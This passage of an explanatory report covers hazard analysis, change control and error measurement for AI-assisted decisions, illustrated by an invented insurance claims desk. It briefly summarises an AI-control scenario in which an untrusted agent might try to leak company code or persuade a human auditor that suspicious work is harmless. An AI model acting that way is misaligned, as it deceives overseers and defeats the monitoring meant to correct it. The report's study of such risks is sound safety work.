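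STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of two scenarios is more likely. Leveson and Thomas object to the usual failure probabilities because these probabilities assume random failures, and people and software don't fail at random. That is a good reason not to assign a failure rate to an individual reviewer. But an insurer can measure how often the desk as a whole gets decisions wrong, and it needs that figure to decide where to spend money.

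### What STPA finds in frontier AI

AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but they describe no systematic method for identifying hazards, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Mylius applied STPA to a scenario, published by other researchers, in which an AI company lets an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness run research experiments while other models and a human auditor watch for attempts to leak the company's code.

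Mylius traced four unsafe actions back to possible causes. One cause was technical. A memory reset might fail without anyone knowing, because nothing verified it. Others were human or organisational. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work was harmless. The company might delay a shutdown to finish urgent research, and its security staff might lack the authority to insist. Mylius argues that the safety case for this scenario would be stronger if it addressed such causes. But the safety case was only a sketch, so it isn't surprising that a longer analysis found more. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things.

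*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose programmers use an AI agent. One of the hazards is that the safeguards don't match the capability or autonomy of the model in use. The resulting constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capability and autonomy at all times. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

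When a company installs a new model, the AI's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring is still designed for the old model. For the insurer, the constraint would require reviewers to be able to catch the current model's errors at the current volume. If they have learned to spot invented clauses but the new model omits real ones instead, the desk violates the constraint from the day of the update.

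A mismatch can also develop slowly. Carlucci and colleagues examined this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which analysts use to look for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several activities combine. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alarm rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the work grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so the safeguards weaken together and an organisation can't count on one to make up for another. This resembles the migration that Rasmussen described.

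### How strong is the evidence?

There is little evidence that STPA or any similar method reduces accidents. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They advocate the method, and their claim concerns scenarios found, not accidents prevented. Their stronger evidence comes from cases in which analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions a blind study of this kind, which compared several methods on whether they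 could identify an accident involving a coolant injection system. Such a study guards against hindsight, but it can't show whether the organisation would have acted on the warning.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Had the company known of these defects at the start, it could likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made after the incidents, and one of the pilot's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

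Comparing similar organisations with and without STPA over several years would give better evidence, but none of these works reports such a comparison. It would be hard to do, because severe accidents are rare and the organisations that adopt a demanding method are probably more careful already. For now, the best argument for STPA is that it can find specific, fixable problems in a few months of work.

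### Reviewing changes before they take effect

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analyst finished. Chemical plants keep theirs current through management of change, a rule that requires someone to review the safety consequences of specified types of changes before they take effect.

The explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in 1974 is a standard example of what the rule should prevent. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe gave way about two months later. The works engineer had left earlier that year and the company had not yet replaced him, so the plant changed its equipment without the person best placed to question the change.

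The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required management of change at plants with highly hazardous chemicals since 1992. Before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts. A "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one, is exempt.

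That exemption would be risky with AI because a new model version and a new reviewer can both look like replacements in kind. The new version can get questions wrong that the older one got right, as Sheng and Lu found, and the new reviewer may never have settled a claim by hand.

### Approving a range of updates in advance

Reviewing every model update from scratch would delay useful updates as well as harmful ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, avoids this with a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each covered update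 without a new application.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives more detail on the methods, which include data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer must also weigh the risks of the planned updates against their benefits. According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, an update needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria. The manufacturer can therefore make updates freely only within limits it has justified beforehand. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

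An insurer could write a similar plan for itself. At the invented desk, technical staff might install an update without further review if, on 1,000 past claims with known answers, it gets no more than 2% wrong and refuses no more than three that the old version correctly paid. The second condition is needed because an update can make fewer errors overall and still wrongly refuse claims that the old version paid.

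Such a test would cover only the model. The FDA's plans also cover changes to the device, so a hospital whose most experienced radiologists retire would need its own rule. A list of triggers for a human-AI system has to include changes in the people and the workload too.

| Trigger for a new analysis | Why the old analysis may no longer hold | What the invented claims desk would examine |
|---|---|---|
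| New model version | Errors may occur where reviewers don't expect them | Which wrong refusals the new version drafts, and whether reviewers notice them |
| New tool or permission | The AI can do things the analyst never considered | Each unsafe action it makes possible, such as sending a letter before approval |
| Staff turnover | Every post is filled, but fewer people have the skill | How many reviewers can settle a claim without a draft |
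| Doubled volume | Each draft gets less time, and more errors arrive | Staffing, targets and the catch rate the desk now needs |
| Lower catch rate | The analyst assumed a more effective check | Whether rarity, trust, lost skill or workload explains the drop |
| Removal of a manual fallback | The desk can't stop the AI and keep working | How families would get paid while the AI is switched off |

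These triggers follow from the evidence on errors and workload, but nobody has tested whether this list prevents harm. If the desk in year 2 doubled its volume to 20,000 claims a month, reviewers would have to catch 75% of errors with half the time per draft to keep escaped errors at 100.

An organisation can lose its manual fallback without deciding to. The written procedure may still require staff to settle claims by hand if the AI fails, long after the last person who could do so has left.

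Drift is the hardest change to cover because nobody thinks to request a review. Chemical plants in the United States must revisit their hazard analyses at least every five years, even if nothing seems to have changed. AI systems would need a much shorter interval. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures that would reveal drift, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of AI work relative to reviewers' capacity, and the delay between an alert and a response.

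### Can the analysis keep up with the updates?

AI may change too often for this kind of analysis to be useful. If a supplier updates its model every month and an analysis takes five months, as the pilot at Google did, the results will describe a model several versions out of date. Mylius considers a related objection, that STPA is too slow and heavy for a fast-moving industry, and replies that analysts can limit it to the losses that matter most.

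Tiered review matches the depth of the analysis to the change. An update within the approved range gets a fixed set of tests and a log entry. After a new permission is added, analysts revisit only the unsafe actions and scenarios connected with it. Letting the AI refuse small claims without a reviewer changes who controls the outcome, so it requires a full analysis. STPA suits this approach because analysts link each scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. Mylius argues that these links make it easier to see which parts a change affects than a long written description would.

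Changes are hard to assign to tiers because someone has to do it before anyone has analysed them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short would have looked minor to most people, but it lowered performance. The people who want a change therefore shouldn't be the only ones who classify it, and someone needs the authority to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody who can reduce it.

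A supplier may adjust a model without telling its customers, so some changes never reach the sorting stage. The desk would therefore have to run its fixed tests on a schedule as well as after each announced update.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose that in year 1 the invented desk gives only a light review to any change that lowers the catch rate by no more than three percentage points. Five three-point drops could lower the catch rate from 80% to 65% and raise escaped errors from 100 to 175 a month without a full analysis. The desk can prevent this by comparing each change with the last fully analysed version instead of the most recent one. The second change would then bring the total drop to six points and trigger a full analysis.

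## How can an organisation measure the errors it misses?

To compare today's catch rate with an earlier one, an insurer needs to know both, but its ordinary records show neither. At the hypothetical claims desk, the file records the correction when a reviewer fixes a wrong draft, but a file with an error she missed looks just like one with a correct decision. The missed error goes unrecorded unless someone checks the file again.

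Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but a customer who is paid by mistake has little reason to report it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who had a similar worry that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy.

### Re-checking a random sample

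The most direct method is to draw released decisions at random and have an experienced person settle each claim again. The estimate is simple:

escape rate ≈ errors found ÷ decisions re-checked

If auditors re-check 1,000 of the desk's year 2 decisions and find 12 wrong, they estimate an escape rate of 1.2%. Because they found only 12 errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

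Auditors who find no errors can use the rule of three. If n randomly chosen decisions are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This is because, when a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. So 300 correct decisions are still compatible with an escape rate of 1%, or 100 escaped errors a month at a desk that handles 10,000 claims a month. A manager who re-checks only 100 decisions in year 2 has a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though 120 errors escape every month.

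The main drawback is the amount of work, nearly all of which goes into confirming decisions that were right. Auditors also miss errors. If they recognise only 80% of the wrong decisions, they will measure the year 2 rate as about 1.0%, which was the true rate in year 1, and conclude that nothing has changed. Hiding the AI's draft and the reviewer's decision from the auditors should help, since they may otherwise trust the draft for the same reasons the reviewer did.

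### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places in the work on purpose to measure the catch rate, and removes before it can do harm. The desk could alter copies of closed claims, so that no customer is waiting for the answer, and mix them in with the live ones. Then:

catch rate ≈ seeded errors found ÷ seeded errors placed

If reviewers find 40 of 100 seeded errors, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. The desk can combine this with the number of real errors its reviewers caught, which it already knows:

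escaped errors ≈ errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

In year 2 reviewers caught 80 errors a month, so an estimated 80 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 120 errors a month escaped. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of roughly 80 to 180. A manager who saw catches fall from 400 to 80 could now tell that the model's improvement explained only part of the drop.

Airports have long measured how often screeners miss threats by using threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener inspecting the image reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these fictional threats, shown to 728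 screeners at a European airport over four years.

Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This held while screeners found fewer than 90% of the images on average. As scores rose, screeners differed less, so they became harder to tell apart. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any screener had seen. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The insurer could therefore use 100 seeded errors to measure the whole desk, but not to decide which reviewers to retrain.

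The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in these tests, with the odds of passing nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in projection score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot.

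The method's main flaw is unrealistic seeds. If the desk's reviewers caught 60% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the formula would give 53 escaped errors a month when the true number was 120. The results could still show whether the desk was getting better or worse if the seeds stayed equally difficult. That takes work, because people learn to recognise seeds they have seen before. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores at the airport rose because screeners became more skilled or because the images became familiar.

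Seeding also changes the catch rate it is used to measure. Adding 100 wrong drafts a month to the 200 wrong ones the AI already produces raises the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 3%, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Airports count this as a benefit. But if the desk stops seeding, it may catch a smaller share of errors in the following months than it last measured.

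### Comparing two independent reviewers

An organisation can also estimate its missed errors from the overlap between two people's findings. Suppose two reviewers check the same batch of drafts without seeing each other's notes. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40 in all. As a formula:

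total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two readers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so they both missed about four others. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, people began using it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected software. It requires a second reading but no planted errors or answer key.

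The calculation assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find than one the first reviewer caught. In practice, both may miss the same kind of error. If the batch also contained 20 drafts that left out an add-on to the policy, and neither reviewer thought to look for add-ons, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40. The real total would be 60, with 24 errors missed instead of four. Reviewers are likely to miss the same errors when both start from the same AI draft. To reduce this risk, one of them could work from the claim documents alone, though this would take longer. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

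Software studies confirm that the method is rough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of it was accurate enough, and estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested it on naturally occurring rather than planted errors in students' requirements documents. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped decide whether to inspect a document again. The insurer could likewise treat a large estimate of missed errors as a good reason to look again, but a small estimate would be weak evidence that few remain.

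### Correcting an automated monitor's count

An automated monitor can read every output, which no team of auditors could afford to do. But the share it flags isn't the share that is wrong, because it misses some errors and flags some correct outputs. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, which is simply its catch rate. Its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged share combines the two:

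flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. Suppose the invented insurer runs a monitor with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity on 10,000 drafts for travel claims, a separate line of business, and the monitor flags 3% of them. The true error rate is then 0.02 ÷ 0.69, or about 2.9%.

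The corrected figure is close to the flagged share only because the number of false alarms happens to nearly equal the number of missed errors. About 290 drafts are wrong. The monitor flags 203 of them and 97 correct drafts, for a total of 300 flags. About a third of the flags are therefore false alarms, and 87 wrong drafts are not flagged.

When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the monitor's specificity. If specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the same 3% flag rate would give an estimated true error rate of only 1.5%, rather than 2.9%. The insurer has to measure specificity by having people label a sample of drafts and comparing their labels with the monitor's. Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows that even with 1,000 correct drafts in that sample, the 2.9% estimate would be uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, before counting any other source of error.

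The same difficulty arises in research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its AI judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it wrongly flagged about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar. The formula gives a negative rate if the judge flags less than 3.2% of a larger set, and the researchers set such estimates to zero. Because they tested only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. An insurer with errors in 2% or 3% of its drafts would need a much larger sample to measure its checker's false-alarm rate precisely enough.

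### How many checks does it take to see a decline?

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the claims desk got worse between year 1 and year 2. If it relies on random re-checks, it must tell an escape rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. If it relies on seeded errors, it must tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%. The number of items it needs in each period is approximately:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

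Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (5% significance).

| Change to detect at the invented desk | Needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Escape rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2% | About 43,000 re-checked claims |
| Escape rate rises from 1.0% to 2.0% | About 2,300 re-checked claims |
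| Catch rate falls from 80% to 40% | About 20 to 30 seeded errors |
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 seeded errors |

The desk handles 10,000 claims a month, so 43,000 claims is more than four months of its output. Re-checking them at ten minutes each would take over 7,000 hours for each of the two periods, whereas the insurer could place 30 seeded errors in a single day.

The required sample sizes differ so much because the sample needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of that change. The catch rate fell by 40 percentage points, but the escape rate rose by only 0.2 points because the better model made fewer errors. An insurer that tracked only the escape rate would probably not notice that its reviewers no longer caught most errors until a less reliable model or a new kind of claim led to more errors.

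Seeded errors can't replace re-checks, though, because a lower catch rate doesn't always mean more harm. If the new model had an error rate of 1%, only 60 errors a month would escape at a catch rate of 40%, fewer than in year 1. Re-checks can also find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. A few hundred re-checks a month would be too few to detect a small rise in the escape rate, but the insurer could base its seeds on the real errors they found.

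### Noticing gradual change

Comparing two periods works well for detecting a sudden drop in the catch rate, but it can miss a decline of two percentage points a month because each month looks much like the last. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) control chart adds up these small shortfalls until their total is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose the desk seeds 100 errors every month. Reviewers normally catch 80% of them, so the desk expects 20 misses, and it allows two more for ordinary variation. Each month it subtracts 22 from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it falls below zero. It investigates when the total passes 16.

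| Month | Seeded errors missed | Misses above 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 20 |

The total passes 16 in month 5. A rule applied to each month separately, with the common limit of three standard deviations, would not yet have raised an alarm, because it would require more than 32 misses in one month. The insurer could get an earlier warning by setting the threshold below 16, but it would then investigate more false alarms.

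If the desk sets a CUSUM chart's baseline for expected misses during a bad month, poor performance will look normal. An alarm also can't show why the catch rate fell. If reviewers learn to recognise the seeded errors while getting worse at finding real ones, the chart won't show the decline.

### Measuring again when the model changes

A fixed test set is a collection of cases with known answers that an organisation runs through every version of a model. Because every version gets the same cases, differences in difficulty can't distort the comparison. Comparing the answers case by case, as well as the totals, shows the organisation where a new version makes errors that the old one didn't.

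A fixed test set becomes outdated as policies change and customers make new kinds of claims. If the test cases leak, a supplier may also train a later model on them. The insurer can add recent claims each year while keeping a core of old ones for comparison.

The monitor also needs a new check. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when errors become more or less common, assuming the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a new model may make errors that the monitor is worse at recognising. Suppose an update leaves the error rate on travel claims at 2.9% but halves the monitor's sensitivity, from 70% to 35%. The monitor would then flag about 2% of drafts. Using the old sensitivity, the insurer would calculate a true rate of 1.4% and wrongly conclude that the update had halved the error rate.

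Correcting an AI judge's scores can make the better model look worse if the correction ignores differences in how accurately the judge grades each model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected the scores with a single set of sensitivity and specificity figures for both models, Gemma 3 appeared 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked well supported.

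Measuring the judges separately for each model and using a different correction method put Gemma 3 ahead again, but by 13 to 15 points. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges seemed to grade them about equally well, yet the shared figures still produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points. These results cover two small models on one benchmark, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

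Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model. This measure is zero for a judge that does no better than guessing. The insurer would therefore need people to label a fresh sample of drafts after each model update. Replacing the monitor requires less new labelling, because the insurer can run the new monitor on drafts from the current model that people have already labelled.

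### Three faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company, despite extensive testing, was late to discover that some answers from Claude, its AI model, had become worse. Three separate faults in the software and hardware that run Claude caused the decline in August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a wrong setting caused another fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects each piece of text and removed an older workaround they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which could make the software drop the most likely next piece of text.

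On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, roughly three weeks after the first fault began. It fixed the routing on September 4, and the fix reached the last outside platform on September 18.

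Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups didn't reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty answer could still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

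If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, then by the rule of three a random sample of 375 real requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even a modest sample would therefore probably have contained an affected answer, but someone would also have had to recognise it as worse. A test run outside the live system might never have encountered the routing fault.

The company's changes address both problems. Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. It added tests for unexpected characters and planned tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because earlier reports had helped it isolate the faults.

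Even after Anthropic fixed a fault, it didn't know all the models the fault had affected. On September 9, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a company notice that listed two faults as resolved, one of which had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reported that this fault had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic had learned this through more user reports.

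### What stands in the way of monitoring

According to the NIST report, the difficulties at Anthropic are common. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after release. Participants reported a lack of reliable answer sets for checking live systems. Correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Organisations also struggle to establish a baseline for normal performance, decide how large a deviation should trigger action, and detect drift.

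Some obstacles come from the way organisations use AI. A measure that suits one task may not suit another, which makes standard tools hard to build. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and human monitoring is hard to expand when a system gains users quickly. Staff may also use AI through personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about, so an insurer's random sample would miss that work.

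How people and AI affect each other over time may be the least studied part of the problem. Questions about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean that researchers have neglected them. One participant asked how to record changes in people's behaviour as they use these systems. An organisation can partly do this by seeding errors, which tests the reviewers as well as the software.

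Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published claims, so their report can't show how common each obstacle is or which methods work best. It also leaves open how often to monitor and whether to do so at set times or after particular events. Several workshop participants named cost as a barrier, and one concluded that monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it. NIST plans further work on how monitoring and logging can help detect AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

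## How much should be spent on catching errors, and where?

An insurer that has estimated how many errors its reviewers miss can work out whether catching more of them is worth the money. In the simplest case, reviewing an item pays if

error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of a review

The left-hand side is the loss that an average review prevents. The rule adapts one that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed for factories that buy parts from suppliers. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, the factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Inspecting every part is cheapest if the share of bad parts is above this ratio, and inspecting none is cheapest if it is below. The choice is all or none because every part carries the same risk, so if inspecting one part saves money,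 inspecting the rest does too.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have paid if more than one circuit in 100 had been bad, but only 15 in 100,000 were. The company tested all 60 circuits in each television and wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking paid if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store did best to check everything.

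Deming assumed that inspection finds every bad part and that a final test stops any faulty product from leaving the factory. A claims desk can't assume either, so its rule for when to check work must account for the share of errors that checking catches, and its cost of an error must include the consequences of sending out a letter with a mistake.

Suppose a review at the hypothetical claims desk costs $5 and an escaped error costs the insurer $400 on average. In year 1, the error rate is 5% and reviewers catch 80% of errors, so a review is worth 5% × 80% × $400 = $16. In year 2, the model is better but the catch rate is lower, so a review is worth 2% × 40% × $400 = $3.20 and the desk loses $1.80 on each review. If the desk could restore the catch rate to 80%, a review would be worth $6.40, which is more than it costs.

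The insurer can calculate the $3.20 without estimating the error rate or the catch rate. Their product is the share of reviews that find an error, and the desk's records show 80 finds in 10,000 reviews. But to choose between reducing review and improving it, the insurer still needs a separate estimate of the catch rate, for example from seeded errors.

How much the insurer should pay for a higher catch rate depends on whether it can stop reviewing claims. At 10,000 claims a month, raising the rate from 40% to 80% would catch 80 more errors and save $32,000 a month. That is the most the insurer should spend on the improvement if a regulator requires it to review every claim. If it can stop reviewing, the comparison is with no review, which would let through 200 errors costing $80,000 a month. Review at an 80% catch rate would cost $50,000 and let through 40 errors costing $16,000, for a total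 of $66,000. The improvement is then worth only $14,000 a month.

### Reviewing the riskiest claims

Unlike Deming's parts, claims don't all carry the same risk. Suppose the insurer has a risk score that identifies a tenth of the claims containing half of the errors. In year 2, those 1,000 claims contain 100 errors, an error rate of 10%. Even at the lower catch rate, reviewing one of them is worth 10% × 40% × $400 = $16, as much as a review in year 1. Among the other 9,000 claims, the error rate is about 1.1%, and a review is worth $1.78.

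| Invented claims desk, year 2, 10,000 claims a month | Cost of review | Errors escaped | Review plus escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 200 | $80,000 |
| All claims, 40% catch rate | $50,000 | 120 | $98,000 |
| All claims, 80% catch rate | $50,000 | 40 | $66,000 |
| Riskiest tenth, 40% catch rate | $5,000 | 160 | $69,000 |
| Riskiest tenth, 80% catch rate | $5,000 | 120 | $53,000 |

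These figures leave out the cost of the score and of raising the catch rate. Careful review of the riskiest tenth of drafts is the cheapest policy. It lets through as many errors as the desk's present practice, with a tenth of the reviewing. Reviewers might well catch more errors in that tenth, since one draft in ten would contain an error and they would have more time for each draft. But it lets through three times as many errors as careful review of everything, which matters to the families who receive the wrong decisions.

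A good score ranks claims by expected loss rather than by the chance of an error. If a mistake on a house fire claim costs $4,000, a review that catches 40% of errors saves more than it costs even when only one such draft in 300 is wrong.

The desk can't stop checking the other 9,000 claims altogether, because it would no longer know whether the score still works. Suppose an update triples the error rate among low-score claims, from 1.1% to 3.3%. Reviewers working on the riskiest tenth would see nothing unusual. But a review of a low-score claim would now be worth $5.33, so the desk should review those claims too. If auditors carefully re-checked 300 of them at random each month, they would find about ten errors instead of three. At $10 a claim, this would cost $3,000 a month.

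Deming attached the same condition to his rule. According to SPC for Excel, a factory that has stopped inspecting must still check often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a related practice in which a manufacturer accepts shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection but inspects everything from new ones until the situation improves. An insurer could treat each major model version as a new supplier and go back to reviewing every claim until it has measured the error rate again.

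### Preventing errors or catching them

Review is only one way to spend money on quality. The usual accounting scheme divides quality costs into prevention, appraisal and failure. At the claims desk, prevention includes testing model updates and improving the information the model receives. Appraisal covers the reviewers, the auditors and any automated monitor. Failure costs can be internal, such as redoing a draft, or external, such as paying compensation after an appeal. According to Quality Magazine, Armand Feigenbaum developed a quality costing model in 1943, and the three-part scheme appeared in his 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

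Textbooks draw the scheme as a graph in which failure costs fall and the combined cost of prevention and appraisal rises as quality approaches perfection. *Goal of Quality Cost System* (Keller and Pyzdek, 2013) describes the version by Joseph Juran and Frank Gryna, in which the best level of quality is the one with the lowest total cost, because avoiding another error beyond that point costs more than the error would.

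The graph has had critics for decades. *Quality costs* (1988) found many such models in the literature but only a few sets of real data, and wide differences between models supposedly based on the same principles. Godfrey, in *Cost of Quality Revisited*, reports that a growing number of leading quality professionals think the original ideas are no longer useful. *Issues in modeling, monitoring and managing quality costs* describes agreement that quality programmes pay well, but no agreement on how to find the best level of spending. It adds that companies tend to reach new quality levels over time as they remove the causes of errors. A curve based on today's methods would therefore put the best level of quality too low.

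For example, suppose 60 of the claims desk's 200 monthly errors in year 2 come from add-ons that the model overlooks, and that the insurer can eliminate these errors by spending $60,000 to have its policy database list every add-on beside the draft. Reviewers were missing 36 of the 60, so the fix saves $14,400 a month and pays for itself in just over four months. To prevent as many escapes through review, the desk would have to raise its catch rate from 40% to 58% and keep it there.

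With AI, spending in one category also changes the value of spending in another. After the fix, the error rate is 1.4%, so a review at the same catch rate is worth only $2.24. The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer. The insurer therefore can't optimise its prevention and appraisal budgets separately, and should recalculate the value of review after each successful fix.

The scheme is still useful as a list of places to look for savings. *Issues in modeling, monitoring and managing quality costs* reports that many companies spend the most on the categories that yield the least. Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006), in *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, found that most quality programmes don't track quality costs, but that companies that track them succeed in reducing them. These companies may be better managed, so the reduction isn't necessarily due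 to the tracking.

### When two checks miss the same errors

If one check misses too much, a natural response is to add another. Suppose the insurer has two checks that each miss 40% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 40% × 40% = 16%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%.

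A correlation of 0.5 between the two checks' misses halves the value of the second check. The second check catches 60% of the errors that got past the first if the misses are independent, but only 30% at that correlation. With an AI error rate of 2% and a cost of $400 per error, the second check is worth $1.92 per claim in the independent case and $0.96 in the correlated one. Either amount could cover an automated monitor that costs a few cents, but not a second human review at $5.

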